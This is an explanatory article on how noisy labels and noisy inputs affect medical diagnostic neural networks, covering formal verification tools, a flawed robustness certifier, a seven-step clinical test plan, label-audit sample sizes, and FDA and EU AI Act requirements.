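Since *r* cannot fall below 0, the network outputs "melanoma" for every diameter between 7 and 9 mm. This proves the result for all of the infinitely many possible measurements in that range. With an error of up to 2 mm, *r* lies between 0 and 2, so the proof only just succeeds, and the tolerance is again 2 mm.

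If the diameter can be wrong by 1 mm and the colour count by one, the lower bound for *r* is −0.5 and the proof fails. In this case, a reading of 7 mm and two colours gives exactly that value, so it is a real counterexample.

A proof can also fail when no counterexample exists. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one equal to the diameter and the other to the diameter minus 1, and *r* is the first minus the second. Then *r* is always 1. But for diameters from 7 to 9 mm, the intervals for the two units are 7 to 9 and 6 to 8, so the calculated range for *r* is −1 to 3. This range is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same diameter. Splitting the diameter range into four half-millimetre pieces solves the problem, because the calculated range for *r* is then 0.5 to 1.5 in each piece.

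Splitting more inputs quickly multiplies the number of cases to check. Cutting each of five inputs into four pieces gives 1,024 combinations, but doing the same with 100 inputs gives more than 10⁶⁰. Many tools therefore split on the hidden units, treating "zero" and "positive" as separate cases. A unit needs splitting only if it could be either zero or positive within the noise range, but 20 such units can still produce about a million cases, and each further unit doubles the number.

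### A leukaemia classifier

In *FANNet* (2019), Naseer, Minhas and colleagues used formal verification to measure how much noise a small diagnostic network tolerates. The network distinguishes acute lymphoblastic leukaemia from acute myeloid leukaemia. It has 20 hidden units and takes five inputs, selected from 7,129 gene measurements. It correctly diagnosed all 38 patients in the training set and 32 of the 34 in the test set.

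The analysis had five steps:

1. The researchers translated the trained network into the language of nuXmv, a model checker. Such a program searches the states that a system can reach, and either confirms a property or returns a counterexample.
2. They compared the translated network's answers with the true diagnoses, without any noise.
3. For each patient, they allowed every input to vary by a large percentage of its value, and nuXmv searched for a combination of errors that led to a wrong diagnosis.
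4. Whenever nuXmv found one, they reduced the range and searched again, until no counterexample remained.
5. They collected different counterexamples and looked for patterns in them.

No combination of errors up to 11% changed the diagnosis of any of the 32 correctly classified patients. At that noise level, a gene reading of 200 could be anywhere from 178 to 222. The 11% limit reflects the most noise-sensitive of these diagnoses. A few other patients were also close to the boundary between the two diagnoses, while some kept the correct diagnosis even with 50% noise. A hospital could use each patient's noise tolerance to decide whose measurements to repeat.

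Naseer and colleagues considered only errors in whole percentages, so the number of combinations is finite. Five genes with 23 possible errors each, from −11% to +11%, give about 6.4 million combinations per patient. A computer could try them all on such a small network. The model checker's advantage would grow with the number of inputs, since ten genes would give 41 trillion combinations.

### Patterns in the counterexamples

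Noise caused more errors in one class than in the other, and about 70% of the training patients belonged to the class with fewer errors. Naseer and colleagues concluded that the uneven training data had biased the network. This is plausible, but patients in the smaller class may have had gene readings closer to the network's decision boundary. Retraining the network on equal numbers from each class would help separate the two explanations.

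The inputs also differed in sensitivity. None of the counterexamples had an upward error in the fifth input. More counterexamples had an upward error in the second input than a downward one. A laboratory could use this to decide which genes to measure most precisely.

These patterns are less certain than the 11% figure because the researchers did not try to find every counterexample, so the ones they collected may not be typical. The 11% figure is unaffected because it depends on there being no counterexamples at all.

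### What the 11% figure leaves open

The proof covers only the tested patients. If the next correctly diagnosed patient comes from the same population, there is about a 1 in 33 chance that it would take less noise to change this patient's diagnosis than that of any of the 32 correctly diagnosed patients in the study. The network also misdiagnosed two of the 34 test patients without any added noise, and noise tolerance does not correct such errors.

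The proof also does not cover errors between whole percentages. A network with two hidden units can calculate *r* = |*e* − 10.5| − 0.3, where *e* is the percentage error in one input and a negative *r* means a wrong answer. The result is 0.2 at both 10% and 11% but −0.3 at 10.5%, so checking only whole percentages would miss the wrong answer. Such a narrow dip is probably rare in a network with 20 hidden units, but the proof does not rule it out.

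The noise model also leaves out some likely faults. It limits the error to 11 percent of each reading, so the proof allows almost no error in a gene with very low activity, even if the instrument has a fixed background error. The proof also does not cover missing measurements or swapped blood samples.

A proof of robustness cannot show whether a network learned from wrong labels. In the toy network, a lesion 4 mm wide with one colour has *h* = 0 and *r* = −2. If the diameter is wrong by up to 1 mm, the sum inside the hidden unit stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so *h* stays 0 and *r* stays −2. If the lesion is a melanoma and the network learned to call such lesions moles, the proof guarantees that it will still miss the cancer despite such errors. Naseer and colleagues compared the network's answers with recorded diagnoses, which would reveal the mistake only if the test label was correct. Noise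 tolerance in healthy patients also doesn't show that a network can detect disease, because a network that calls everyone healthy is right about those patients however noisy the inputs are.

### Larger networks

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2019, and an annual competition now compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The best tools combined bounds with splitting, as in the toy example, but their bounds accounted for how hidden units depend on the same inputs.

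Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next competition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

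The table compares the leukaemia network and some networks from the 2026 competition with Inception-v3, the design used in the 2016 retinopathy network and the 2017 skin cancer network described earlier.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Problems solved by the 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia classifier | About 160 | 5 genes | – |
| Aircraft collision warning | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
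| Networks for small everyday pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072–9,408 | 337 of 400 |
| Inception-v3 | About 24 million | About 268,000 | – |
| VGG-16, for everyday pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is therefore not the main obstacle to verification. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16, which is larger than Inception-v3. Some of those problems are much easier than others, though, because they range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The vision transformers, which use the attention method common in language models, have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG-16 but were harder to verify. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary, how far, and how many hidden units this leaves undecided.

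Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verifying them is still difficult. The next table shows results that Ladner and colleagues report for networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly with a proof that the stated noise cannot change the answer. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Pictures and network | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No result after 1,000 seconds |
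|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At the smallest CIFAR-10 noise level, the wider network was more accurate on clean images but had lower certified accuracy, partly because more of its verification problems timed out. A hospital that chose a network for its certified accuracy could therefore get one that makes more mistakes on clean images.

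The noise in these proofs is also very small. A change of 8 brightness levels is about 3% of the range, while the eczema network described earlier lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when photographs became 20% darker. If every pixel could vary separately by 20%, a proof would have to cover a vast number of images no camera would produce, and probably some that should get a different diagnosis.

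One solution is to describe a realistic fault with only a few numbers. If every pixel darkens by the same amount, a tool has to check only one variable. A competition benchmark applies this idea to handwritten digits, using one network to generate slanted versions of each digit. The tools then check whether a second network, the classifier, recognises every version within a certain range. The 2026 winner solved all 72 of these problems. The proofs cover only distortions that the first network can generate, so their value depends on how well it imitates real ones.

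### Chest X-rays and probabilistic guarantees

Medical examples are still rare. Neither competition report describes a benchmark with medical images. The closest benchmark uses two small sentence classifiers, one of them for medical chatbots. Each takes 30 numbers that represent a sentence. In 2026, the winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 problems in this benchmark. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because numbers within the allowed range may not correspond to any real sentence.

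In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a verification tool that their group has used on networks that segment lung X-rays by assigning a label to every pixel. The researchers use a probabilistic method because, they say, exact verification is not feasible for segmenting such large images.

The method runs the network on random inputs from the noise range and calculates a region that should contain nearly all of the network's outputs. If the whole region is acceptable, the network passes. With settings that Tumlin and colleagues use for another network, the method takes 9,230 samples per property and gives at least 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of random noisy inputs produce outputs inside the region.

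A similar calculation shows why thousands of samples are enough. If one noisy input in 1,000 gave a wrong answer, the chance of missing every such input in 6,905 random samples would be 0.999⁶⁹⁰⁵, or about 0.1%. The computation required depends much less on network size than it does for an exact proof.

The guarantee is weaker than a proof because up to one noisy input in 1,000 can fall outside the region. Like the noise tests described earlier, it covers only the kind of noise in the samples, although it does quantify the remaining uncertainty.

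NNV3 can also analyse networks for three-dimensional data, such as medical scans, but the researchers demonstrated this on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. They say it does not yet handle attention, so it cannot analyse diagnostic systems that use language models.

### Mistakes in the certifiers

Flaws in the program that issues a certificate can make the certificate unreliable. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues.

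That certifier calculates a limit on how fast the difference between two of a network's output scores can change as the input changes. In the toy network, *r* changes by at most 0.5 for each millimetre of diameter, so the diagnosis of a lesion with *r* = 1 stays the same if the error is below 1/0.5 = 2 mm. If the certifier underestimates this limit, it certifies too wide a range of errors. With a limit of 0.05, for example, it would certify the lesion for errors of up to 20 mm.

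Tobler and colleagues caused such an underestimate in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

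Another flaw led the certifier to approve any case in which all the output scores were equal, although the slightest change can break a tie. The third flaw was that rounding could reduce the calculated limit to zero in networks with very small weights.

The researchers had to construct special weights or inputs to exploit these flaws, so ordinary certificates may often be correct. They also wrote their own certifier and used a program verifier to prove its code correct, assuming a few standard mathematical facts. On a digit-recognition network trained with Leino and colleagues' robustness method, the new program certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the older one. The main danger is that a hospital could rely on a certificate for a network that someone has manipulated.

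The new certifier handles only simple networks without added constants, such as the −4 in the toy example. It took 19 hours to calculate the limits for a network that classified just 57.7% of small everyday pictures correctly. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples changed the answer on one computer but not on another, so rounding can matter.

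Other tools make mistakes too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. Another tool had 955, partly because of a late programming error. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123, but it had ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

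Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that no counterexample exists may require repeating the whole analysis. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future competitions to require, for each such claim, a written proof that a separate program could check.

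## Testing for noise before a diagnostic network is used

A doctor can check a written rule such as "biopsy any lesion that has changed colour" by reading it, but nobody can check a network's weights that way. Hart and Wyatt argued in 1990 that doctors can judge such a "black box" only by its training data and its performance on test data, and Wyatt repeated the concern in the *Lancet* in 1995. Label noise makes this concern more serious, because if the training and test labels come from the same archive, the same mistakes can undermine both kinds of evidence.

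Dybowski and Gant replied in 2001 that people already accept statistical models because of their results. They argued that most people would approve a model's use if it is a reasonable choice, extensive tests show that it is accurate enough over a wide range of inputs, and someone keeps monitoring it. They saw no reason to treat networks differently, but acknowledged that an explanation can reveal an error by contradicting known facts. A doctor who saw the rule "violet ink means melanoma" would have deleted it immediately, whereas researchers needed an experiment to discover how ink affected a network.

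Their reply depends on thorough testing, which was rare at the time. Smith, Nugent and McClean (2002), in *Implementation of intelligent decision support systems in health care*, treated "inherent performance" as the core of a formal evaluation. The term refers to the quality of a system's outputs, such as how often its diagnoses are right, rather than whether doctors like it or it saves money. The same researchers reviewed studies of medical neural networks in 2003 and found that only about 12.5% evaluated inherent performance adequately. Readers could not tell whether the other networks were accurate. Smith and colleagues suspected that a lack of agreed criteria was keeping such systems out of hospitals.

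Tests in real use are still uncommon. A more recent review by Susanto covers 32 studies of machine-learning systems that support clinical decisions. Only 12 reported real-world performance, and performance got worse in clinical settings.

### A test plan

The evidence described so far supports seven steps:

1. Check a random sample of labels against a reference standard. Dataset audits found that error rates differ greatly between archives and between diagnoses, so a developer cannot assume a figure.
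2. Build a clean test set. The comparison of dermatologists' votes with biopsies showed that shared mistakes can inflate a network's score.
3. Retrain the network with extra label noise. Controlled experiments found that the same amount of noise can be harmless in one dataset and ruinous in another.
4. Degrade the test inputs by faults measured in the clinic. In the skin experiments, repeated photographs revealed more unstable answers than artificial changes did.
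5. Report sensitivity and specificity separately, at the threshold the clinic will use. Controlled experiments with label noise showed that a network with a higher AUC can miss more cancers.
6. Set a rule for refusing poor inputs. Observation of Thai clinics showed that refusals can protect patients but also burden them.
7. Run the network silently on live patients before doctors see its answers. Studies in clinics show that results on stored data can be too optimistic.

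Dybowski and Gant add that evaluators must compare a network with a standard statistical method. If logistic regression does equally well on the clean test set, it is usually the better choice, because doctors can inspect its weights. A formal proof can strengthen the fourth step for a small network, but it cannot reveal wrong labels.

### How many labels to check

Suppose a developer expects about 2% of an archive's labels to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

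*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the margin. With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.01, *n* is 753. The auditors would expect to find about 15 wrong labels.

The formula assumes that the uncertainty is equally large in both directions, which is not quite true for low error rates. If the auditors find 15 errors among 753 labels, an exact calculation gives a range from 1.1% to 3.3%. To keep the upper end at 3%, they need to check about 1,150 labels. The size of the archive hardly matters. The required sample under the formula falls only from 753 to 700 for an archive of 10,000 patients, and stays at 753 for an archive of a million. Auditors should sample patients rather than images, since five photographs of one lesion usually share a label and any mistake in it.

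The auditors' errors also affect the measured rate of wrong labels. If they misread 1% of the cases, an archive with 2% wrong labels will appear to have about 3%, so a single tired reader is not accurate enough to measure such a low rate.

A label error rate of 2% may be acceptable in training data, but in a test set for a rare disease it would make even a perfect classifier look poor.

A low overall error rate can also hide the most dangerous pattern, in which sick patients are labeled healthy. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients in an archive are sick, and 30 of them are labeled "healthy". If there are no other mistakes, only 0.3% of the labels are wrong. A random sample of 753 would contain two or three of these errors, and the archive would pass almost any audit. But the labels miss 30% of the sick patients, which biases a network trained on them towards missing such patients too.

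To measure missed disease, auditors should start from patients known to be sick, for example from a cancer registry, and look up their labels in the archive. With an expected rate of 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, the same formula gives a sample of only 81 patients. This method misses patients whose disease nobody confirmed, so the true rate is probably higher than the measured one.

Auditors need a separate sample of labels for each rare form of a disease. If they check 60 labels for one form and find no mistakes, the true error rate for that form could still be as high as 5%.

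### Building the clean test set

The size of a clean test set depends mainly on how many sick patients it needs. By the same formula, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes around 140 sick patients, and measuring a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point takes around 1,800 healthy ones. A clinic where 1% of patients have the disease would need about 14,000 consecutive patients to find 140 who have it.

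A developer can save time by adding confirmed cases from a specialist hospital. Those patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise, so the measured sensitivity may be too high. The share of alarms that are correct will also be too high unless the developer recalculates it for the clinic's own mix of patients.

The best reference standard cannot be used for many healthy patients. For example, nobody should remove an obviously harmless mole just to improve a dataset. A developer can instead check whether the mole has changed after a year, which is weaker evidence than a biopsy but better than the original visual examination. Borderline patients should stay in the test set, with their results reported separately, because removing them makes the test easier than diagnosis in the clinic.

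### Adding noise to learn what the existing noise costs

An audit measures how many labels are wrong but not how much the errors affect the network. A developer can estimate that effect by adding more label errors, measuring how the network's performance changes, and extrapolating back to error-free labels.

Suppose an audit finds that 10% of sick patients are labelled "healthy". The developer relabels as "healthy" a random 20% of the cases still marked "sick", which raises the share of mislabelled sick patients to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If retraining on these labels lowers sensitivity on the clean test set from 85% to 76%, sensitivity has fallen by half a point for each of the 18 points of added noise. At that rate, correcting the original 10% might raise sensitivity by about five points, to 90%.

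The AUC helps to identify why sensitivity has fallen. If the AUC stays the same, the extra noise has probably just moved the decision point, and a lower threshold may be enough. If the AUC falls too, the network has probably memorised wrong labels or has too few correct ones left, and the developer needs better labels.

This estimate is rough, because the loss may not follow a straight line. Clark's small networks performed almost as well with 10% one-sided noise as without it, but deteriorated quickly as the noise increased further. The developer should therefore test several noise levels and train the network several times at each, because results vary by chance between runs.

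Randomly flipping labels also cannot reproduce a mistake that many doctors share. To test the effect of such a mistake, the developer has to train the network twice on the same cases, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. Hekler and colleagues did this with labels from doctors' votes and then from biopsies. A few hundred cases can be enough to detect a large difference between the two networks.

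### Measuring the clinic's own faults

A curve of accuracy against brightness or blur is useful only if the developer knows how often each level occurs. The eczema network described earlier was clearly less accurate when photographs were 20% darker. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients five times each and finds that brightness varies with a standard deviation of 8%. If the variation follows a bell curve, only about 0.6% of its photographs are at least 20% too dark. In a clinic with a standard deviation of 20%, about 16% are, so the same network could be acceptable in the first clinic but unsafe in the second.

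Repeated photographs from one camera do not reveal a fault that affects them all, so the developer should also compare photographs taken with different cameras, in different rooms and by different staff. For systems that use lists of findings, the developer should remove whole categories as well as single findings, because a clinic with no laboratory will lack every laboratory result.

### When to refuse an image

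An ordinary network always outputs one of its diagnoses, whatever the input, but the idea that a network should sometimes give no diagnosis is old. Dybowski and Gant describe radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to a typical example. If a new patient's data are far from every example, the program can flag the data as unfamiliar.

The harm from refusing to read a poor photograph depends on what happens to the patient next. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of them sick, and a fifth of the photographs are poor. On good photographs, the network detects 95% of the sick people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. On poor photographs, it detects 60% and wrongly flags 10%. The table compares three rules for the 2,000 people with poor photographs. For the last rule, we assume that three quarters of the retaken photographs are good.

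| Rule for poor photographs | Sick people referred, of 20 | All people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Let the network judge them | 12 | 210 |
| Refer everyone | 20 | 2,000 |
| Retake them and refer those that are still poor | 19 | 590 |

Referring everyone finds eight more sick people than relying on the network, but it requires 1,790 more examinations. Retaking the photographs finds seven more and requires about 380 more examinations. Where specialists are scarce, using a better lamp and taking a second photograph may help patients more than improving the network.

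Developers should report the refusal rate next to the sensitivity, because a network can look more accurate by refusing more of the difficult cases. In this example, a developer who left out the poor photographs would report a sensitivity of 95%, although the network finds only 88% of the disease when it has to judge everyone.

### Running silently on live patients

In a silent run, the network analyses each new patient, but doctors make their decisions without seeing its answers, so its mistakes harm nobody. The run tests everything at once, including the clinic's cameras, software and patients.

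A clinic that sees 100 people a day, 1% of them sick, would need about 140 working days to collect 140 sick patients. The doctors' own diagnoses are not a good enough reference standard, so specialists should re-examine the patients on whom the doctor and the network disagree, and a random sample of those on whom they agree.

A silent run is shorter for common diseases. It can also stop early if the network is clearly failing, provided the developer has decided in advance what counts as failure.

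### What American regulators require

A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission to sell a diagnostic network in the United States, but most of the FDA's detailed advice on AI is not binding. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft from January 2025 that covers a device's whole life, including its data, risks and user interface. In the draft, the FDA also asks developers how they established their reference standard.

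Early in 2026, the FDA still had the final version, which would only be advisory, on its B-list of documents to complete. Guidance on AI is again among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

In its 2007 advice on diagnostic tests of all kinds, the FDA recommended reporting sensitivity and specificity together and warned against re-checking only the cases where a test and its reference standard disagree.

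Some types of device have their own binding rules. On 30 November 2026, the FDA issued a final order classifying software that analyses pictures from swallowed camera capsules, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The order sets "special controls", conditions that every manufacturer of such software must meet, to address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA had first applied this classification in December 2023, so the order mainly wrote it into the regulations.

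The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. In both versions, the regulators advise developers to keep test data separate from training data, use a suitable reference standard, test under clinically relevant conditions and monitor the device after release. They do not specify how many labels to check or how much noise a network should tolerate.

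### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on both noisy labels and noisy inputs, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* says that training, validation and test sets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", and that developers must properly manage steps such as labelling and cleaning. The accompanying explanation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 67*, makes clear that the requirements for data sets also cover their labels.

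Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in its surroundings. The European Commission's *Article 15* mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and a refusal rule could be one of them. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's answers influence its later data. The hospital that records every cleared patient as healthy and then trains on those records has created such a loop.

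These duties are hard to enforce without numbers. A developer could argue that a network which fails on slightly dark photographs is as resilient as possible, and neither article sets a minimum level of resilience to judge that claim against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness rules. Article 15 leaves the details of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

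The Act was originally due to apply in full by 2 August 2027. In July 2026, an amending regulation moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawmakers gave the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, recitals). The 2028 date applies to devices that need an outside body's assessment under medical-device law, which includes most diagnostic software.

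Many networks will be exempt for longer, because a system on the market before that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that manufacturers can keep selling new units of the same model. A network trained on badly labelled data and released in July 2028 could therefore remain in use without ever meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to systems in some public hospitals.

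The rules could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical devices did not get the broader exemption that machinery received, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* pointed out. Until 2028, manufacturers must still follow Europe's medical-device regulations, which require clinical evidence and reliable software but have no specific rules on training labels.

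### Standards and gaps

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, from 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers formal methods of the kind used on the leukaemia classifier. Both international documents are voluntary, and neither sets limits such as how much blur a mammogram network must withstand. Harmonised European standards, once they exist, will matter more, because a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

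The table compares the test plan with the general rules as of December 2026. It leaves out special controls for particular types of device.

| Step | United States | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a sample of labels | Advised only in general terms | Binding duty to limit errors, but no audit method or sample size |
| Build a clean test set | Advised | Binding in general terms |
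| Retrain with added label noise | Absent | Absent |
| Degrade inputs by measured faults | Advised only in general terms | Binding duty of resilience, but no test or level |
| Report sensitivity and specificity separately | Advised | Binding duty to declare accuracy, but no fixed measures |
| Set a rule for refusing poor inputs | Absent | Optional, as a fail-safe |
| Run silently on live patients | Absent | Permitted as real-world testing, but not required |

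Retraining with added noise is the easiest missing step to add, because once a clean test set exists it needs computing time but no new patients. Omitting a silent run is more serious, because no other step tests the network and the clinic together.

Rules for the newest systems are still at an early stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models, and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

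### The cost of clean labels

The expense of specialists' time, the most practical objection to this plan, is a weak argument against auditing a sample but a strong one against cleaning a whole archive. If three specialists each spend two minutes on every image in an audit of 753, the work takes about 75 hours, or roughly two working weeks for one person. Giving the same attention to all 128,175 photographs used for the 2016 retinopathy network would take nearly 13,000 hours, or about seven working years.

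The cost is higher when the reference standard is a biopsy, a scan or a year of follow-up. Small companies and hospitals in poor countries may be unable to pay, and a strict rule could leave the market to a few large manufacturers. Shared test sets would spread the cost. Their owners would have to keep the labels secret, as the group behind the skin cancer benchmark does.

### The cost of delay

Delay can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from them. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who profit from faster approval, but that does not make its argument wrong.

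In the Thai screening programme, regional specialists missed 6.6 more of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease than the network did. At that rate, if a similar network ran silently until it had screened 140 patients with the disease, the specialists would miss about nine more of them than the network.

Suppose a fault makes the network miss ten more of every 100 sick patients than the specialists do, and that without a silent run nobody would notice until the network had assessed 1,000 sick patients. The fault would cause 100 extra missed diagnoses. If we weigh those 100 against the nine from the delay, the silent run is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above about 8%. That chance is unknown for any particular network, but the drop in performance that Susanto found in clinics suggests that it is not negligible.

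The clinic can also avoid most of the harm from delay. Once a doctor has recorded a diagnosis, a specialist can promptly examine any patient whom the doctor cleared but the network flagged. Those patients then benefit from the network during the test, though this requires some extra examinations.

### Leaving it to monitoring

Another objection is that no test can anticipate every fault, so regulators should approve networks sooner and monitor them more closely. Tests before release cannot include cameras that come out later or diseases that have since changed. Dybowski and Gant also defended black boxes on the condition that they were monitored. The AI Act will require manufacturers to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish a template for it by 2 September 2027.

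*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final FDA guidance that lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a plan for future changes to its network. The manufacturer can then correct the network faster, because changes covered by the plan don't each need a new application. A manufacturer that expects to find wrong labels could include retraining on corrected ones in the plan, along with the tests the new version must pass.

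Monitoring works well for faults that people can see, such as a sudden rise in refused photographs or false alarms, but much less well for missed disease. If 1% of 10,000 people are sick and the network has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it clears about 9,400 people, ten of whom are sick. A random check of 750 cleared people would find, on average, fewer than one of the ten. Linking the network's answers to later diagnoses would find more, but only after the disease had progressed enough to be noticed.
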